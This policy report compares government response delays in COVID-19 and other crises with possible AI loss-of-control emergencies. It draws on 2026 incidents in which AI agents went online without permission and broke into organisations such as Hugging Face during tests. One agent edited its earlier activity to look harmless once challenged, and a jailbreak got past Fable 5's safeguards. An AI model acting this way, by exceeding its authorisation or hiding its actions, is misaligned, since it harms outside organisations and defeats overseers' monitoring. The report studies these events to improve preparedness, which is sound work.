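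These figures overstate how long governments were in doubt, because officials can reach a conclusion and act on it before announcing it. American intelligence had a fair idea who was behind WannaCry in about a month, and who was behind NotPetya in less than five. But even a month is a third of the time available to act in *AI 2027*. The record also makes it less plausible that the United States and China would each become sure enough of the other's guilt to go to war, as they do in Joshua Clymer's scenario. Real governments have hesitated for much longer over much smaller accusations, and then mostly responded mildly. Clymer's AI overcomes this hesitation by forging the intelligence that would normally leave governments in doubt.

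### Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during security tests. Meta also said its models had broken into real systems.

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. In about late May, one of its teams saw agents going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Between 9 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible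 but not whose model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the model was its own.

It is less clear when the government found out. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. On 23 July a White House official said the President's technology adviser had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, Reuters).

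About eight weeks passed between the first observation and OpenAI's announcement, and attribution took only the last few days. As in Britain in 2020, the harmful delay was in convincing people that the threat was real, though here those people worked for the company. The break-in began twelve days after the dismissed alert.

Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company notified the organisations on 27 July and that neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It dated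 from January, so the longest detection delay was about seven months.

AISI was much faster. Its agents began acting outside their instructions on 25 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff had stopped every test within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI then told the affected platform and contacted others involved. It admits that monitoring designed for the tests would have caught the problem sooner. But AISI is a government body that was running the agents on its own machines, had its own logs, and needed no one's permission to switch them off. Governments are rarely in that position, since companies run nearly all advanced AI.

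The 2026 record includes only the incidents that somebody found, one of Anthropic's largely by luck, and nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered. It therefore can't rule out the possibility, raised in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a capable AI would never be noticed. But there was plenty of warning in OpenAI's case, which is evidence against the claim that AI systems of this kind give no warning before they do something serious.

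### The cryptography findings

The quickest official response to an AI finding came a few months later. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from an unreleased model, including a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. By 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had assessed the results, said it was still confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

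Three days is misleadingly short, though, because officials had already had time to study the question. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic had told the US government before publishing. The company had also shared the work with outside cryptographers on 16 November, and they posted CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of publication. They judged that the attack would need vastly more computation than existing attacks that were already impractical.

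Governments learned of a second set of discoveries before the public did. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and said his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

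On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found these weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish exact discovery dates. So outsiders can't work out how long the government took, which may have been a couple of weeks or most of the autumn.

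Replacing the vulnerable systems will take far longer than acknowledging the problem. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. If the response lag includes the time until a measure takes effect, it is months at best and probably years, even in this well-handled case.

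### Does disclosure by the developer explain the speed?

Disclosure explains much of the difference in attribution. The people behind WannaCry had reason to stay silent, so investigators had to work out their identity from fragments of code. OpenAI came forward five days after the victim went public, which settled a question that might otherwise have taken months. Disclosure also helps with detection elsewhere, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own.

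But the cryptography findings were easy in other ways. There was no culprit to identify, nobody was trying to conceal anything, and experts could check the mathematics without access to a company's records. The discovery also reflected well on the companies. They have less incentive to admit that a model has broken into someone else's servers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in August, according to Axios. Companies might therefore be quickest to disclose what embarrasses them least. The summer's incidents are some evidence against this, because Anthropic and AISI reported problems that their victims had not traced to them. OpenAI, however, identified itself only after Hugging Face had gone public.

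A company also can't disclose what it hasn't noticed or has decided not to worry about. A reporting rule would have helped on 27 June only if it had covered an alert that the on-call staff thought was minor.

Existing rules wouldn't have covered it reliably. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The White House's framework for advanced models has no process for reporting incidents publicly, and Congress has not defined what an incident is, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would require reports of certain grave events, but only those outside structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, and all the incidents disclosed that summer happened during testing.

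In *AI 2027*, a leak gets the news out within about a month, which looks rather optimistic by comparison. If the news instead took eight weeks to come out, as at OpenAI, and leaders then took 32 days to engage with it, as in Britain, the total would be 88 days, almost the whole three-month window. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from very different cases, but neither is the worst on record.

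### Why AI is harder to watch

A virus leaves evidence wherever it spreads, and any competent laboratory can sequence it, but most of the evidence about an AI system is in its developer's logs. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Problems with freely downloadable models are even harder to detect, because anyone can modify and run the models unobserved.

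The system may also behave differently when someone is watching. Somani and colleagues warn that test results may not carry over to ordinary use. After a member of the public challenged one agent during AISI's incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The edit was fairly crude, and AISI is unsure whether the agent thought it was in an exercise. A more capable system could presumably hide its activity better, which would make a clean record weaker evidence that it had behaved well.

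Health officials can count cases and deaths, but Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs for loss of control of AI, and no clear threshold at which an incident should become an emergency. That gap matters, but early 2020 suggests that filling it wouldn't be enough, because many governments still waited when they had case counts and a formal declaration.

### Proposed warning systems

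Researchers have suggested several ways to shorten the delays. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular government interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. Emergency plans would specify their triggers, and officials would practise them in drills. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting loss of control, and ask governments to consider mandatory reporting. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and tracking computing resources.

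The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has borrowed a method called Indications and Warning from the intelligence services. Analysts decide in advance which observable steps would come before an attack, then watch for them. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, one of the institute's staff gave presentations in Shanghai and Beijing on a version for AI loss of control. If Chinese and American analysts watched for the same signs, each side might find the other's warnings easier to believe. But the method was built for enemies who have to move troops or fuel missiles. An AI might need few visible preparations, or might know which ones the analysts were watching for.

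Inspectors seem the most useful of these ideas because they could see the logs, which would help them both detect a threat and identify its cause. A hotline would mainly speed up reporting. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues use to test the government, worried employees don't know whom to contact, and the whistleblower in *AI 2027* goes to a newspaper. Neither inspectors nor a hotline would do much about disbelief, which caused the longest delays in Britain in 2020 and at OpenAI in 2026.

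Automatic triggers might reduce these delays. If OpenAI had had a firm rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a test, the staff on call would not have had to judge how serious the alert of 27 June was. Such a rule would produce false alarms, but restarting a test is easy. Stopping a company's main project or accusing China of an attack has much more serious consequences, and few presidents would let a preset rule make those decisions. Governments and companies are therefore most likely to adopt automatic triggers for small early measures, which help only if there are visible early signs.

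## When governments act late but forcefully

A government can take months to believe in a threat and then do far more about it than anyone expected. In early March 2020, officials in most of Europe thought national lockdowns were infeasible, but by the end of the month most of Western Europe was locked down. Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a state-run AI project depends on this kind of reversal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials see the warnings and continue anyway. Many readers will find this plausible because they expect politicians to act too late.

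### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in 2016 that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, an error he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution. Others expected the world to run out of resources, or computers to fail at the turn of the millennium.

Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters also slide between predicting and warning. "If nobody acts, there will be a disaster" may be true but still be a poor guide to what will happen, because somebody usually acts. The second cause is a particular worry with catastrophe scenarios. *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast, but its authors presumably hope that readers will act to prove it wrong.

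Schubert's evidence was a handful of examples, and critics answered with disasters that people saw coming and didn't prevent, such as the collapse of major fisheries. Nobody in the exchange had the representative sample of old warnings needed to settle the matter. But Schubert claimed only that the bias was one reason to be less pessimistic, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He thought that people expect sleepwalking almost everywhere, but that it depends on the circumstances.

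### The forecasts that failed in 2020

COVID-19 was a better test of the idea because people had written down their predictions. An essay from mid-2020 collected some of the gloomiest. One forecaster wrote on 1 March that 190 to 760 million people would die. Another doubted that most governments could suppress the virus without copying China's harshest measures, such as sealing people into their flats. Within a few months, several countries had suppressed it with much milder measures, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 1% chance of more than 80 million deaths.

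The essay concluded that the early pessimism, which its author had shared, was half right. Governments had planned as badly as the pessimists expected, but they and their citizens then reacted much more strongly than predicted. The essay called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, roughly "we who are about to die don't want to". This report calls it late strong response.

Some of the error came from early data rather than from misjudging behaviour. The data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need hospital treatment, which was far too high and made the death forecasts too high as well. But that can't explain why people misjudged which measures governments would impose. The author also chose the predictions himself after noticing the pattern, so they illustrate it but don't reliably show how common it is.

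### The feedback loop

The effect worked partly through an unplanned feedback loop. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. With the original virus and no precautions, R was around three, so cases and then deaths rose quickly. Rising deaths frightened people into staying at home and governments into imposing closures. Once R fell below one, deaths fell too, people relaxed, and R climbed again. Deaths hold steady only when R is one, so the loop tended to keep R near one.

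Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) found the pattern that late but forceful action would produce. In every country and US state they studied, the growth rate of daily COVID-19 deaths fell from a high level to nearly zero within 20–30 days of the 25th death, then stayed around or below zero. People who die of COVID-19 typically do so about three weeks after infection, so daily infections must have stopped growing around the time of the 25th death or within about ten days after it.

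Such similar results in places with very different rules suggest that official orders were not the only cause. Voluntary caution is the obvious other explanation, and foot traffic fell sharply before many lockdowns began. But other factors could also have slowed the virus. For example, the most sociable people may have caught it first, leaving it fewer chances to spread.

The loop stops daily deaths from rising, but it can leave them high. R can be one with ten deaths a day or with a thousand, depending on how many it takes to frighten people. Deliberate policy can push R below one, so that daily deaths fall. According to the 2020 essay, European lockdowns held R at 0.6–0.8 for a while, and Wuhan's lockdown got it down to 0.4.

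### How lockdowns spread

Almost 80% of 36 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March 2020, although their hospitals, populations and outbreaks differed widely. This finding comes from *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020), which covered 15 January to 30 March 2020. If every government had been responding to its own death count, lockdowns should have arrived at quite different times.

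The data came from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which records daily whether each government has recommended or required a measure such as closing schools, and whether the measure applies nationwide. Sebhatu and colleagues counted a country as adopting a measure on the day it covered the whole country. They then modelled the time from each country's first confirmed case to adoption.

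For each country in its region that had already adopted a measure, a country's own rate of adopting it rose by about 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). The country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption. More democratic countries were somewhat slower to act, but more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

This looks like governments copying each other, although shared alarm could produce a similar pattern. The number of earlier adoptions rises over time, so anything that alarmed all of Europe in mid-March might show up in the model as the influence of neighbours. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for the WHO's pandemic declaration on 11 March, and their main results didn't change. They also found a weaker effect when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of within a country's own region, which fits copying better than general panic.

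Copying also helps explain how governments found a remedy so quickly. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, told the Covid Inquiry that nobody had thought lockdowns possible until China imposed one, according to an opinion piece in UnHerd. Lockdowns were missing from the official plans, but they became normal policy within about two months because one government had tried them.

A first drastic restriction on AI might spread from country to country without a treaty, as lockdowns did. But a government that stops its AI companies may worry that this will put it at the mercy of countries that haven't stopped theirs, a risk that lockdowns did not carry.

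### The cost of being late

Britain's response to Covid-19 had to be so strong partly because it was so late. By 13 March 2020, it was clear there were several times more cases than officials had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The government advised people to keep apart on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The Inquiry thinks the order was right by then, but that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the milder measures had come sooner.

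The UK Covid Inquiry cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier leads to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48% (RTHK, *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives*, 2025). In the model, the week's delay therefore nearly doubled the number of deaths. The estimate describes something that didn't happen, but delay will similarly increase the harm from any threat that grows exponentially.

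Despite this experience, the government acted late again in the second wave. In July, it lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk, and none of the UK's four governments had planned much for a second wave. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have avoided the national one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed tighter rules, but did not impose a two-week closure until 23 October. The Inquiry called the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable", according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

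Scotland did better that autumn by quickly introducing strict local measures, which let it avoid a nationwide lockdown. All four UK governments had learned by the time the Delta variant appeared in March 2021, and they postponed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated. One disaster was not enough to teach most of them, which gives some reason to doubt that a single AI warning shot would make governments act promptly.

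### Would people obey?

British officials hesitated partly because they doubted that the public would put up with a lockdown for long. On 9 March, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, warned that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigued". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, made a similar argument three days later. Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, tried to trace this idea but found no source that anyone would acknowledge. The government's scientific advisory group conceded in its minutes of 13 March that, for quarantine, "the evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive".

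By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Harvey reviewed the research and found too little to justify a policy, but he had signed the letter, so he was not a neutral judge. The Behavioural Insights Team, a policy unit that press reports had linked to the idea, later wrote that there had been strong evidence that most people would comply and keep complying. The team had a reputation to protect, but the surveys mostly support its claim.

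The largest long-running study of compliance is Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt's *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (2022). It followed 50,851 British adults from April 2020 to February 2021 and repeatedly asked them to rate, from one to seven, how far they were following official recommendations. About a third stayed near the top throughout. Just over half slipped during the summer and returned to roughly their former level in the second wave. The remaining 15% dropped sharply and never fully recovered, but were still at about five in February.

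Ganslmeier, Van Parys and Vlandas (2022), in *Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown*, used data on over 105,000 people and found that compliance was high at first but fell substantially between March and May 2020. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and the most compliant were more likely to stay in the study, so actual compliance was probably lower. *Considering the Role of Behavioural Fatigue in the COVID-19 Lockdown Debates* finds only slight declines during the same lockdown.

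Estimates of how well people followed COVID-19 rules depend on what the survey asks. *Household visitation during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites survey data in which over 90% of British people kept their distance most of the time, and another survey in which 92.8% of Londoners admitted breaking at least one rule. Both can be true, and a virus slows down if most people keep most of the rules. However, one serious violation might be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous AI training.

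The winter recovery fits the feedback loop, in which people become careful again as danger returns. It doesn't rule out fatigue, because a relaxed summer could also have given people time to recover. But the advisers had expected people to give up just as the epidemic peaked, and most didn't. That mistake slowed the government, and ministers could easily make it again by underestimating what voters would accept in an AI emergency.

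### An early response to a false alarm

The United States made the opposite mistake in 1976, when it acted quickly against a pandemic that never arrived. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza that scientists thought was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Congress quickly provided the money, and in August it passed a law making the federal government take on the vaccine manufacturers' legal liability, because insurers had refused to cover them. Vaccination began in October. Officials halted it in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. By then, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine.

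In 1976, the US government announced a national swine flu vaccination programme seven weeks after the first warning, when only one person had died, so governments don't always wait for many deaths before acting. Officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind, and vaccination was a familiar remedy. Even so, more than six months passed between the announcement and the first injections, which would be too slow for the three-month window in *AI 2027*.

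A false alarm may also weaken the response to the next one. Harvey notes many reports that people who evacuate for a hurricane or wildfire that never comes are less willing to leave after the next warning. Governments might react similarly if they halted AI development at great expense over a system that proved harmless. But nobody could be sure that the system would have stayed harmless, so supporters of the halt could still claim success.

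### Prepared for something else

Britain had prepared for influenza, and misplaced confidence in its plans helped to slow its response to COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. But Britain's National Security Risk Assessment still leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above that probability threshold, so the two-year limit is probably the bigger obstacle to including them.

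Crude measures can partly make up for a wrong plan. Lockdowns work against almost any disease that spreads through close contact, and officials can impose them before they understand the details. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to cut off computing power or shut down the systems in use, since neither requires knowing why a model misbehaved. Mengesha and colleagues compared what governments need in existential crises with what they need in lesser catastrophes, and the additional needs were all for containment of computers, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. But they judged that governments that had not prepared could seldom use the rated capabilities in time. In 2020, by contrast, ministers could order people to stay at home without building anything first.

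### Why AI might be different

People who stayed at home in 2020 protected themselves, whatever anyone else did. But a company that stops developing AI gives up money and prestige, and the danger remains if its rivals continue. Self-interest kept the feedback loop going in 2020 even where governments did little, so we should expect a much weaker response to AI without it. Self-interest would also explain why governments did so little in January and February 2020, when acting would have been costly and hardly anyone felt at risk.

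The survey by Wright and colleagues gives this argument some support. The people whose compliance fell most were younger and healthier on average, so they had less to fear from the virus. But they were also less empathetic, which suggests that concern for others kept many people compliant too. Politicians also have a private motive to act, because a leader who holds back after neighbouring countries have acted risks being blamed if things go wrong. And if an AI is likely to turn on its owner, as Daniel Kokotajlo fears, stopping it protects the owner. But stopping its own AI doesn't protect a country from one built elsewhere, so I expect self-interest to do more to stop a model that has already frightened its makers than to stop a race between countries.

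Speed is a more serious problem. If a danger doubles every week, a two-week delay makes it four times as large. If it doubles every two days, the same delay makes it 128 times as large. According to the 2020 essay, the actual response would have been ample for a virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2, and hopeless for one with an initial R of 8. A fast takeoff could be like the second virus, except that an AI might at some point be able to prevent any further response.

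Governments moved quickly against Covid in 2020 once they were convinced of the threat. Britain took ten days to go from clear evidence to a compulsory lockdown, and most of the OECD acted within two weeks. At that speed, even a few months of AI takeoff might leave enough time to respond, if the evidence convinces leaders near the beginning. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave almost no time.

Restrictions might also come in time but not last. A limit on computing power doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so the permitted computers could do more every year. If governments panic only when AI is close to superintelligence, a ban might hold for just a few years. Highly persuasive AI systems could also help weaken it. Britain's experience in 2020 gives some reason for concern, because the country entered its Covid lockdown without a strategy for leaving it and reopened too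 fast that summer once deaths fell.

But emergency measures need only last until something better replaces them. COVID-19 restrictions slowed the virus while scientists developed vaccines, which then took their place. An AI ban would need a similar replacement, such as a reliable way to align the systems or an agreement that rivals can verify. Without one, a few years' delay would still be worth having, but the danger would return when the ban ended.

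### When to expect a late strong response

Together, the cases suggest that governments are likely to respond strongly, though late, when people can see the harm, know a remedy, have time to correct their mistakes and can't gain much by leaving the sacrifice to others.

| Condition | COVID-19, 2020 | Swine flu, 1976 | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Daily counts of cases and deaths | One death and the memory of 1918 | Possibly none until too late |
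| Known remedy | Keeping people apart, as China had done | A vaccine | Shutting down computers, which no government has tried and which works less well once copies spread |
| Time for feedback | Weeks, with several chances to tighten the rules | Months before the expected outbreak | Years in a slow takeoff, perhaps none in a fast one |
| Few free riders | Caution protected the cautious | Vaccination protected the vaccinated | Whoever stops may lose ground to whoever doesn't |

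One condition can partly make up for the absence of another. In 1976, a vivid precedent compensated for the lack of visible harm, and in 2020, a remedy that people could apply immediately compensated for some of the lost time. Free riding is harder to offset because even a government that sees the danger clearly may decide that stopping alone would make things worse.

These conditions also vary between AI crises. An AI-assisted epidemic would fill hospitals, and health ministries would know roughly what to do, so governments would quite likely respond forcefully, though probably late. A model that behaves well while it gathers influence would meet almost none of the conditions. A scenario with passive governments is therefore much easier to believe if the AI stays hidden than if it first causes a series of public disasters.

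## How far governments can command AI companies in an emergency

A government that decides to act against a dangerous AI still has to get the company running it to comply. The scenarios mostly assume one of two extremes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President merges most of the AI industry within weeks and nobody sues. In Clymer's story and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, no official has effective control over the company. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release, a real case that fits neither extreme.

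### The order of June 2026

The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times about the launch and heard no objection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had not revealed significant concerns.

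Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor, though. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

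The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

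Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. People on Anthropic's side say that the company was told in a call at about 1 p.m. to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's call, nobody outside the company could use either model.

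The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening. Officials evidently expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Amodei that the aim was to get the models off the market.

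The evidence for an emergency looks thin. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including one from a Chinese company, and every one could produce the only working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was "way out of line" with the report. The better defence of the order is that officials could not know within a day whether the next jailbreak would be as harmless, and the safeguards were restricting real abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

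This government did act, but it didn't reserve its strongest measures for the worst events. When OpenAI's agents actually broke into Hugging Face a month later, the White House's first public response was that it was monitoring the situation.

### An old power put to a new use

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries,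 such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the model stays on the company's servers and the user sees only its answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a determined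 engineer can reconstruct the original source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but also doubted that it covered remote use.

Few people had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy would normally review a licence application. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that the government assesses the risks of advanced models itself, through a testing centre in the Commerce Department. His account is hard to reconcile with the report that the department's tests had found little to worry about.

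The President had agreed to the controls, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, so the department was not acting on its own. But the order came so fast because it skipped the usual reviews, which also meant few people had a chance to say the evidence was weak.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5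 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in return, the company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government gained more from these promises than from the new classifier.

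The order also affected OpenAI, which it did not name. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until 8 July for approval to launch it widely. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did, so this is evidence that Washington can restrain a favoured company as well as a disliked one, at least to the extent of delaying a public launch by twelve days.

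On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the President signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to show models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but did not publish them, and Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that much of the process was confidential. The details were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the system covered.

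The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler nearly confirmed this when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out. The think tank, a liberal critic of the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects to doing so in secret and without standards that a company could meet or a court could apply. Amodei had himself called for a power to block dangerous models two days before the letter, but with protection against arbitrary decisions.

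*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues on more practical grounds that a government will find companies and allies less cooperative in the next crisis if it can't explain why it restricts one model and leaves similar ones alone. Some of this damage to cooperation appeared at once. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

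### Agencies and courts that disagree

By the time of the June order, Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. No American company had received that label before. The military was cutting off a supplier it relied on. A retired general noted in PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Claude, Anthropic's main model family, was in wide use across the government, even on classified work.

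The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and the courts split over them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because the laws differ.

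Government agencies were also inconsistent. The NSA had pushed for controls on Mythos, yet Nextgov reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply-chain dispute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A week later, the government made Anthropic disable AI systems for allied governments that depended on them. Sacks denied any connection between the export order and the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

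A scenario in which "the President" simply takes control of a company leaves out the possibility that government departments might work against each other. In a real emergency, one department might try to shut a model down while another tried to keep it running for its own operations.

### Steel mills, ventilators and a pipeline

The best-known attempt to take over an industry began on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman, facing a strike that he thought would deprive the army of weapons, ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The order took effect within hours. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf while the companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had exceeded his powers, and he returned the mills at once. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

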